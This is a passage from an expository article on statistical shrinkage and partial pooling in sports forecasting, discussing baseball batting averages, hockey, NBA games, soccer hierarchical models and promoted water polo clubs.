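Because pitchers bat so seldom, maximum likelihood estimated the spread among players mainly from regular hitters. The estimate was small, so it pulled every player's forecast strongly toward a common center. That center corresponds to a batting average of about .266, which was too high for the pitchers, who hit .145 in the second half. The simple average of all the players, about .240, was a little closer.

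Weighting the errors by at-bats reduces the pitchers' influence on the score. It lowers the relative error of the maximum-likelihood version from 0.902 to 0.607 and raises that of the simple group average to 1.12. The maximum-likelihood version was therefore reasonable for regular hitters and poor for players with few at-bats.

The method of moments, with its larger estimate of the spread, and James–Stein kept more of the difference between pitchers and hitters. Both still assume one center for everybody, whereas the nonparametric method, which had the lowest error on the mixed group, doesn't. It uses the formula

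$$\hat\theta_i=X_i+\sigma_i^2\,\frac{g'(X_i)}{g(X_i)},$$

where σ*ᵢ*² is the variance due to luck and *g* is the density of the records one would expect among players with that much luck in their averages. Brown estimated *g* by smoothing the actual records.

If *g* is a normal curve with mean *m* and variance τ² + σ*ᵢ*², then *g*′/*g* equals −(*Xᵢ* − *m*)/(τ² + σ*ᵢ*²), and the formula becomes ordinary partial pooling. If *g* has one peak for pitchers and another for hitters, a record near the lower peak moves toward that peak instead of toward the overall average. The method can therefore partly separate pitchers from hitters without data on which players are pitchers. Estimating a whole curve requires data on many players, which may be why the method did worse than the other methods on the 81 pitchers alone.

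Knowing who the pitchers were helped more than any of these methods. Brown's figures imply that using one average for pitchers and another for everyone else would have had a relative error of about 0.27, compared with 0.51 for the nonparametric method on the mixed group. The maximum-likelihood version also improved when applied to each group separately. It had the lowest error of any method on the pitchers, whose batting averages were unrelated to how often they batted.

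Brown mentions the statistician Shane Jensen's suggestion that dividing players further, by fielding position, might help. Jensen, Shirley and Wyner (2009) used such grouping in *Bayesball* to estimate how well players field. In 2005, 138 players were in center field for between 1 and 531 relevant fly balls each. Separate estimates for players with few chances were highly variable, so Jensen and his coauthors gave the players at each position a shared prior.

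### Checking the formula for the gain

If the prior is right, partial pooling should have *n*/(*n* + *K*) times the squared error of the unpooled estimates. For nonpitchers, Brown put the variance of true abilities on the transformed scale at about 0.0011. One at-bat has a variance of 1/4 on that scale, so *K* is 0.25/0.0011, or about 227 at-bats. (This is far below the 600 implied by Palmer's figures for regular hitters. Brown's sample includes occasional players, who tend to hit worse, so its abilities vary more.)

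The nonpitchers averaged about 158 at-bats in the first three months. The predicted ratio is therefore 158/(158 + 227), or 0.41, close to the 0.39 or 0.40 that Brown found for partial pooling.

That agreement is partly luck. The same calculation gives the group average a relative error of 158/227, or 0.70, but the actual figure was 0.38. The calculation misses because 158 is an average over players with very different numbers of at-bats, and those with the fewest contribute most of the error in the unpooled forecasts. Brown's figures imply that the players' own averages were about as noisy overall as if everyone had had 94 at-bats.

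With 94 at-bats, the formula predicts 0.41 for the group average, close to the actual 0.38. But it predicts at most 0.29 for partial pooling, well below the actual 0.39 or 0.40. In 2005, partial pooling did much better than the players' own averages, as expected, but it didn't have the expected advantage over the group average. Results varied enough in Brown's simulations that the missing advantage could be due to chance. The link between ability and playing time may also have contributed, because the model assumes the two are unrelated.

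Brown also estimated how long it takes for a player's own average to forecast better than the group's. After half a season, the expected squared error for nonpitchers was 1.154 using their own averages and 0.380 using the group average. Both figures are summed over players and exclude outcome noise. The first error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of at-bats while the second stays the same, so the two become equal after about three times as many at-bats, or one and a half seasons.

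For pitchers, the same calculation gives 3.4 seasons, assuming their ability stays constant that long. For the mixed group, it gives only about 3.6 months, because a single average is a poor forecast for both pitchers and hitters.

Brown's correction for outcome noise also works for Phelan and Whelan's teams. Their averages and standard deviations determine the mean squared error at each date, and the outcome noise is about 0.25 times the number of games left. (Their printed formula for the unpooled standard deviation contains the pooled errors, but the published values don't fit it, so this looks like a misprint.) The ratio of pooled to unpooled error in 2017, with the noise removed, was:

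| Date | Actual ratio | Predicted ratio, *K* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| May 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| May 15 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| June 1 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| July 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| August 15 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| September 15 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The formula predicted pooling's gain well in April and May. By July the gain was smaller than predicted, but a single season is a weak test that late in the year. On July 1, the expected difference in mean squared error was about 10, with a standard error of about 7, and the actual difference was about 1. On August 15, pooling was slightly worse in mean absolute error but slightly better in mean squared error, 18.5 against 19.1, because it made fewer large misses.

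### Whether ability stays fixed during a season

Both baseball tests assume that results from one part of the season are evidence about the rest. Brown checked this assumption for batters by comparing each player's average in the two halves of 2005. If ability is constant, the difference divided by its standard error should follow a standard normal distribution. Among 496 players the fit was close, with no large outliers. A formal test found a slight departure (*p* = 0.046), too small to matter much for the forecasts.

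Monthly averages gave no convincing evidence of changing ability either. The most erratic player, Izturis, hit .333 in April and .350 in May but .105 in June. Among 514 players, luck alone would produce a record at least that erratic in 5 to 6 percent of seasons.

Over ten-day periods, Brown did find 32 players out of 419 whose records varied more than a constant ability would explain. The procedure limits the expected share of false findings to 5 percent. Possible reasons for the variation include injuries and runs of strong or weak opposing pitchers. These short-term changes seem to average out over a month or more, so they do little harm to a forecast of half a season. However, Brown tested individual batters, and a team can also change by trading players.

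### College hockey

Tests outside baseball are less informative about early forecasts. Whelan and Wodon compared models on 255 college hockey tournament games, too few to show whether maximum likelihood or a model with a prior equivalent to two games forecast better. Both are Bradley–Terry models, which account for each team's opponents, and both clearly outperformed a simpler model based on each team's ratio of wins to losses. The simpler model outperformed coin tosses.

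*Prediction and Evaluation with Bradley-Terry* (Whelan, 2018), an earlier version of the comparison, covered 16 tournaments and included more priors. One was a normal prior on log-strength with a standard deviation of 1. Another was part of a hierarchical model that estimated the spread, using a prior based on the spreads in those same 16 seasons. Whelan concluded that Bradley–Terry was definitely better than guessing, but that its variants could hardly be distinguished using 240 games.

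The formulas predict this null result. In a typical season, the unpooled log-strengths of college hockey teams had a spread of about 1.0, compared with about 0.27 in baseball. A rough correction for luck gives a *K* of only about 4 games. Teams play 30 to 40 games before the tournament, so by then the best estimate gives their own records almost 90 percent of the weight.

Even a prior with exactly the right spread would lower the expected log loss by only about 0.003 per game. Over 240 games, that would roughly double the probability assigned to the full set of results, but a few lucky or unlucky games could cancel that advantage. A better test would forecast the rest of the season from each team's first three or four games, when the prior should have about as much weight as the results.

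### Basketball seasons with missing games

Justin Jacobs has been using video to reconstruct NBA games from the 1984–85 to 1995–96 seasons. When he wrote *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, he had logged about 17 percent of them. He used each team's record in the logged games to estimate its wins over the full 82-game season.

If a team has won *w* of *n* games played, the unpooled estimate of its wins over an 82-game season is 82*w*/*n*, and the pooled estimate is 82(*w* + 5)/(*n* + 10). The pooled estimate adds ten average games, five wins and five losses, which is within the range of 9 to 11 for *K* implied by the spread of basketball teams.

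Jacobs reports that pooling substantially reduced the error for teams with few logged games, but he publishes errors only for the unpooled estimates. Some of those, added up over the 12 seasons, are:

| Team | Share of games logged | Estimated minus actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Bulls | 52.3% | +40.2 |
| Los Angeles Lakers | 38.7% | +31.7 |
| Detroit Pistons | 23.0% | +1.0 |
| Phoenix Suns | 13.0% | −21.2 |
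| Utah Jazz | 12.4% | −200.7 |
| Cleveland Cavaliers | 10.9% | −141.0 |

The unpooled estimates missed by about 2.7 wins per season for teams with more than 30 percent of their games logged, and by more than 9 for teams with less than 15 percent. These figures understate the errors in individual seasons, because an estimate that is too high in one year can cancel one that is too low in another, so Detroit's total of +1.0 doesn't mean that each of its seasons was estimated well.

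Chance can't explain the largest errors. Jacobs had logged about 122 of Utah's 984 games. If they were a random sample, the 12-season total would typically be off by about 42 wins, but it was off by more than 200. The surviving video isn't a random sample because, according to Jacobs, it overrepresents important games and, for teams with little coverage, road losses to strong opponents.

Pooling corrects for luck in a small sample but not for a biased choice of games. It helps if a good team's logged record is below .500, because moving the estimate up toward .500 also moves it toward the team's true winning rate. If the logged record is too low but still above .500, pooling moves the estimate further from that rate. The logged games also come from throughout each season, so the comparison provides little evidence about forecasting from the opening weeks, when the forecaster has every game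 played so far.

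## When the league-wide prior misleads

A league-wide prior pulls every team's estimate toward the same center. This is reasonable if the teams are exchangeable, meaning that the forecaster knows nothing beforehand that distinguishes one from another. Exchangeable teams can still differ widely in strength. In most leagues, however, the teams are not exchangeable, because last year's results, new players and promotion from a lower division give the forecaster reason to expect more of some teams than of others before the first game.

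Partial pooling underestimates exceptional teams even when the prior is correct. This is a flaw in the prior only if the forecaster could have identified those teams in advance.

### Clemente and limited translation

Efron and Morris could have singled out Roberto Clemente before their 1970 batting test because they knew from other seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. The James–Stein formula still pulled his estimate toward the same average as those of the other 17 players. Its forecast was .290, but he hit .346. If a forecaster had expected him to hit .320 and given that expectation the same weight as the formula gave the group average, about 170 at-bats, his 18 hits in 45 at-bats would have produced a forecast of (18 + 54.4)/(45 + 170), or .337.

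Efron and Morris also proposed a remedy that requires no outside information. Their limited-translation rule uses the James–Stein estimate but limits how many standard errors it can move from the player's own record. A constant *s* sets the limit, from 0, which gives maximum likelihood, to 1, which gives James–Stein. For these players, an *s* of 0.8 limits the move to 0.68 standard errors, or about .045 of batting average, whereas James–Stein had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard errors.

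The limit at *s* = 0.8 changes seven of the 18 forecasts:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.8 | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .334 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .313 | .329 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .292 | .308 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .277 | .287 | .222 |
| Campaneris | .200 | .249 | .249 | .242 | .285 |
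| Munson | .178 | .244 | .233 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .208 | .194 | .200 |

In theory, the rule with *s* at 0.8 lowers the worst possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of his own average, while keeping 80 percent of James–Stein's reduction in total error. In 1970 it nearly eliminated the error for Clemente and reduced it for Alvis, but it made the other five forecasts worse. The total squared error rose from 5.01 to 5.83, though the milder version with *s* at 0.9 lowered it to 4.49.

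Munson had the largest error under every method, and limiting the shrinkage made it larger. The limiting rule depends only on how extreme a record is, so it keeps Munson's misleading .178 for the same reason it keeps Clemente's .400. Telling the two cases apart would have required outside information about the players.

### A prior mean in the wrong place

Suppose a baseball league adds a new team made up of players whom the other teams could spare. Its true strength is .380, but the forecaster pools its record toward .500 with *K* = 80. Let *d* be the distance between the prior mean and the true strength, here .120, and let *v* = *p*(1 − *p*) be the variance of one game, here .2356. The expected squared error of the pooled estimate is

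$$\frac{nv+K^2d^2}{(n+K)^2}.$$

The first term comes from luck in the team's record and the second from the misplaced prior mean. The error of the unpooled estimate is *v*/*n*. Pooling is therefore worse when

$$n>\frac{Kv}{Kd^2-2v},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. For the new team this gives 27.7, so pooling is worse than maximum likelihood from the 28th game onward. The typical errors are:

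| Games played | Team's own record | Pooled toward .500 | Pooled toward .400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | .146 | .107 | .025 |
| 28 | .092 | .092 | .028 |
| 40 | .077 | .084 | .029 |
| 81 | .054 | .066 | .029 |
| 162 | .038 | .047 | .026 |

The last column shows how much accuracy the forecaster loses by using the wrong prior mean. A prior mean of .400 is also slightly wrong, but it gives much smaller errors than either alternative all season.

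If *Kd*² is less than 2*v*, pooling is more accurate for any number of games. With *K* = 80, this holds for teams within about .077 of the prior mean. The same condition applies to a group of teams if *d*² is their average squared distance from the prior mean. If the teams in a group vary around their own average as much as the prior assumes, and that average is more than one between-team standard deviation from the prior mean, unpooled estimates become more accurate for the group after enough games.

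A wrong prior mean does little harm in April because early baseball records are noisy. For the first 16 games, even a forecaster who ignored the new team's results and always predicted .500 would have a smaller expected error than one who used the team's own record. In basketball the mistake matters much sooner. For a team that wins 20 percent of its games, pooling toward .500 with *K* = 10 is worse than maximum likelihood from the third game on.

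### Over-shrinkage in soccer models

In *Bayesian hierarchical model for the prediction of football results*, Baio and Blangiardo (2010) found that their model of Italian soccer pulled the best and worst teams too far toward the average. In the model, each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution. The logarithm of a team's scoring rate is the sum of its attacking ability, its opponent's defensive weakness and, for the home team, a home advantage. The attacking abilities share one normal prior, and the defensive weaknesses share another.

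The slides for Baio and Blangiardo's 2009 talk, *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for the Prediction of Football Results*, compare the 2005–06 table with simulations from their hierarchical model. Juventus won 91 points, but their simulated median was 76. Treviso, at the bottom, won 21 points and had a simulated median of 35. Empoli, in mid-table, had 45 in both.

These gaps don't prove that the model shrank too much, because the simulations came from a fit to the same season, and a good model shouldn't reproduce the part of Juventus's 91 points that was luck. As a rough check, goal differences across the 20 teams had a variance of about 650, of which luck would contribute about 99, so the right amount of shrinkage would keep about 85 percent of each team's goal difference. The model kept 77 percent for Juventus, 81 for Milan and 78 for Treviso, so by this estimate it shrank slightly too much.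 Juventus had also won more points than Milan with a smaller goal difference, which a model based on goals attributes to luck.

Baio and Blangiardo's solution was a mixture prior. R-bloggers' *More football*, a repost from Baio's blog, describes its three classes as top teams, strugglers and average teams. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the class means and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ the weights on a team's own record *y*, the estimate is

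$$\hat\theta=\sum_{g=1}^{3}P(\text{class } g\mid y)\,\bigl[m_g+w_g(y-m_g)\bigr].$$

A mixture prior moves a team's estimate toward the average of the top teams, instead of the league average, when results clearly identify the team as one of the best. Results are rarely that clear early in the season. In the simplified baseball league with strengths of .400, .500 and .600, a 9–2 team still had a 36 percent chance of being average. A mixture therefore helps less in the opening weeks, unless the forecaster uses outside information to classify the teams.

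Baio and Blangiardo reported that the mixture fitted the observed results better, but a more flexible prior can improve the fit without improving forecasts of later matches. In *A mixture model for predicting football teams' performance*, Polettini and De Icco (2012) generalized the idea so that the data also determine the number of classes, and applied it to the 2010–11 Italian season.

A shared prior can also shrink trends too much. *A comprehensive survey of the home advantage in American football* (2024) estimated how home advantage in high-school games changed over time in each of the 50 states. With one prior for all the states, the estimated spread of their trends was only 0.006, which the paper describes as almost implausibly small. Most states' trends moved sharply toward the common value, but those of Texas, California, Pennsylvania and Ohio, which supplied about 27 percent of the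 games, hardly moved. Over-shrinking one part of a model doesn't necessarily spoil its forecasts, however. The estimates of home advantage in 2023 changed little, apparently because each state's own baseline made up for some of the shrinkage.

### Heavier tails

Another remedy keeps a single center but replaces the normal prior with one that allows more extreme strengths. A common choice is the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|θ − *m*|/*b*). A normal prior moves a team's estimate more the farther its record is from the center, but a Laplace prior never moves it by more than σ²/*b*, where σ² is the variance of luck in the record. This works much like Efron and Morris's limit.

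In baseball, the choice between a normal and a Laplace prior makes almost no difference in April. If both have a standard deviation of .058, the posterior mean for a 9–2 team is .541 with the normal prior and .542 with the Laplace. The record is only about two standard errors from .500, so it is weak evidence that the team is exceptional. After 162 games, the posterior mean for a 110–52 team is .623 with the normal prior and .641 with the Laplace. The Laplace prior shrinks ordinary teams more, so the posterior mean for a 90–72 team is .538 with the normal prior and .530 with the Laplace.

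*Competing Process Hazard Function Models for Player Ratings in Ice Hockey* (2012) compared normal, Laplace and combined priors and used the combined one for its main results. Only the 2010 Washington Capitals and the 2012 Boston Bruins differed clearly from average. With so few exceptional teams, a prior with heavier tails can improve little. Varin and Firth's simulations also suggest that the normal prior is fairly safe, since its forecasts stayed accurate when the true strengths had heavy tails.

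### Prior means that differ between teams

A forecaster who knows which teams are likely to be strong can include that information in the prior. The simplest way is to give each known group its own mean, as with pitchers and other batters in Brown's test. More generally, each team's prior mean can depend on last season's results, its roster or ratings of its players.

A better prior mean also deserves more weight. Suppose the extra information explains a share *R*² of the variance in true strengths. The remaining variance around the new prior means is (1 − *R*²)τ², so the number of prior games rises from *K* to

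$$K_{\text{new}}=\frac{K}{1-R^2}.$$

With baseball's *K* of 80, information that explains half of the variance makes the prior worth 160 games. It also lowers the typical error of the pooled estimates after 11 games from .052 to .038. The 11 games alone reduce the error only from .056 to .052, so in April a good preseason forecast can improve the estimates much more than the results so far.

*Predictive Modeling of Lower-Level English Club Soccer Using Crowd-Sourced Player Valuations* (2024) tested whether fans' estimates of players' market values improve forecasts. For Germany's Bundesliga, a rating system without these values had a Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities, of 0.1991. Adding them lowered the score to 0.1968, closing more than a third of the gap to the betting odds, which scored 0.1930. The player values also improved forecasts for Germany's second division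 and Scotland's top two divisions.

Basketball lineups need this kind of prior even more. An NBA team uses more than 600 lineups, or sets of five players, in a season. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026) report in *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* that the average lineup has the ball only about 17 times and defends about as often. They rated individual players on the 2022–23 season and used those ratings to predict how each lineup would do in 2023–24. A lineup's prior mean for scoring was the league average plus its five players' offensive ratings, and they built the one for defense the same way. A ridge penalty then pulled the lineup's estimate toward its own prior mean instead of the league average.

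The model was first fitted to the first four weeks of the season and used to forecast the fifth, then refitted with one more week of data at a time. Its forecasts were more accurate than the lineups' raw scoring rates, by a larger margin for lineups with fewer possessions. For lineups with more than 500 possessions, the raw rates did almost as well.

Much of that advantage could come from shrinkage alone, because the raw rates were not shrunk. Lineups that had never played before are a better test of the prior means, since Petridis and Pelechrinis compared those forecasts with the league average. The model's error was about 5 percent lower, which is surprisingly large for single possessions. Points per possession have a standard deviation of more than 1, while the best and worst offensive teams differ by only about 0.13, so even perfect knowledge of every lineup should reduce the error by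 only about 1 percent. The result supports using player ratings, but the size of the gain is doubtful.

Individual records can also add little when a model already has good background information. In *What If They Took the Shot?*, Mahmudlu, Karakuş and colleagues (2025) used distance, angle and other circumstances to predict whether soccer shots would score. They fitted the model to 25,253 shots from the 2015–16 season and tested it on 10,447 later ones. Adding a partially pooled effect for each player hardly improved the predictions.

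Last season's results, the most readily available information, can also mislead. The Spanish club Girona finished third in 2023–24 and 16th the next season. A prior based on last season should therefore move each team partway back toward the league average and allow for large changes.

### Promoted clubs

Newly promoted clubs have no recent results in their new league, and they are usually weaker than the clubs already there. *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017), which used maximum likelihood, left out the first five rounds of each Premier League season to avoid this problem. The soccer model in *RMCMC* (2013) instead gives promoted clubs their own prior mean and variance and ignores any earlier seasons they spent in the league.

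Leonelli (2026), in *Relegation, promotion and the components of scoring in water polo*, tested how much information such a prior should include. The data cover 940 matches over five seasons in Italy's top division. In each season, two of its 14 clubs had just won promotion from the second division. Leonelli compared three priors for promoted clubs:

- One gave all promoted clubs the same mean, estimated from the data.
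- Another adjusted that mean for the club's second-division record, including its points and goal difference.
- The third used a returning club's earlier seasons in the top division.

The common mean for promoted clubs was well below the league average. These clubs started with an expected rate of even-strength goals (those scored when neither side has a player temporarily sent out) about 16 percent below average and conceded about 35 percent more. Accounting for this improved preseason forecasts. The ranked probability score, which measures the error in forecasts of wins, draws and losses, fell from 0.1722 to 0.1636, and goal forecasts improved by about two and a half standard errors.

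Using second-division records raised the average forecast error from 2.82 to 8.19 goals per team in each match, mainly because the first test had only two promoted clubs from which to estimate the adjustment. Even across all ten promoted clubs, a club's second-division record had no clear relationship to its later strength. Leonelli suggests that only some skills carry over. Promoted clubs had scored on 41.8 percent of their extra-player attacks in the second division, above the top division's average of 37.9 percent, but the model predicts only about 32 percent for them after promotion. The prior based on earlier top-division seasons also did badly, though only one club, Salerno, had returned during the period.

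According to Leonelli, Ridall and Titman similarly found that promoted English soccer clubs' results in the lower division were little help in predicting which of them would do better. This may be because clubs replace so many players after promotion.

Leonelli compared season-ahead forecasts from models with different amounts of detail about how teams score, and none clearly forecast goals better than a simple model with fixed team strengths. The only gain came from the common mean for promoted clubs. Average goals per team per match rose from 9.91 to 13.49 over the five seasons, and uncertainty about that level outweighed any differences between the models. A prior on team strengths can't correct for a league-wide change in scoring.

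When Leonelli updated the models every three rounds during 2025–26, the more detailed models forecast results better than the simple one. The special prior for promoted clubs no longer helped, with a score of 0.1393 compared with 0.1372 without it. The prior seems to help mostly before the promoted clubs have results of their own.

### Strengths that change

The advantage of partial pooling fades during a season because a team's record keeps growing. If the team's strength changes, however, old games gradually lose their value as evidence. Forecasters often allow for this by multiplying the weight of each game by a factor δ, slightly below 1, every time the team plays again. The total weight of all past games then approaches a limit:

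$$1+\delta+\delta^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

If a game loses half its weight after 20 more games, δ is .966 and the limit is about 29 games. When the discount matches the rate at which strengths drift, the discounted record is about as accurate as 29 games by a team of constant strength. With *K* = 80, the prior's weight therefore stays at roughly 80/109, or 73 percent, however long the season lasts, and the pooled estimate's expected squared error stays at about 27 percent of the unpooled estimate's. With constant strengths, the prior's weight would be 33 percent after 162 games, and the pooled estimate's error would be 67 percent of the unpooled estimate's.

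This permanent advantage depends on the league's average and spread staying the same while individual teams' strengths change. A preseason forecast for a particular team goes out of date just as its old games do, so its weight should also fall over time. If strengths hardly change, discounting old games just discards useful data. Brown found little sign that batters' abilities changed over a season, so a half-life of 20 games would be far too short for such players.

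The soccer study that left out each season's first five rounds tried half-lives from 30 days to two years and chose the one that forecast best. Others estimate the rate of change within the model. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli (2025), in *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction*, divided each of five seasons into halves and used a team's ability in one half as its prior mean for the next:

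$$\beta_{i,t}\sim\text{Normal}\left(\beta_{i,t-1},\,\frac{1}{\phi_t}\right).$$

Here β*ᵢ*,*ₜ* is the attacking or defensive ability of team *i* in half-season *t*. The larger the precision φ*ₜ*, the closer the model keeps abilities to their previous values.

The data determine φ*ₜ through a spike-and-slab prior, which combines a narrow distribution around a large precision (the spike), for periods in which teams change little, with a wide distribution over small precisions (the slab), for periods of upheaval such as a transfer window. Attack and defense have separate precisions. In the journal version, Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli (2026) also gave each team its own precisions.

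The 2025 version compared the method with two older ones that assume a constant rate of change, using six scoring models in each of the German, English and Spanish top leagues. In forecasts of the second half of 2024–25, the new method had the lowest Brier score in ten of 18 comparisons and tied in one. In England it was best with only one of the six scoring models. It never beat either older method by more than 0.011 on the score's scale of 0 to 2.

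The method looked better over the last three rounds, where it had the lowest score in 12 comparisons, and best in the final round, where it had the lowest score in all 18. But the final round had only nine or ten matches per league, and the same matches counted in all six comparisons for that league. All the forecasts also began at midseason or later, so they didn't test the method in the opening weeks, when summer transfers have just changed the teams and few results yet show by how much.
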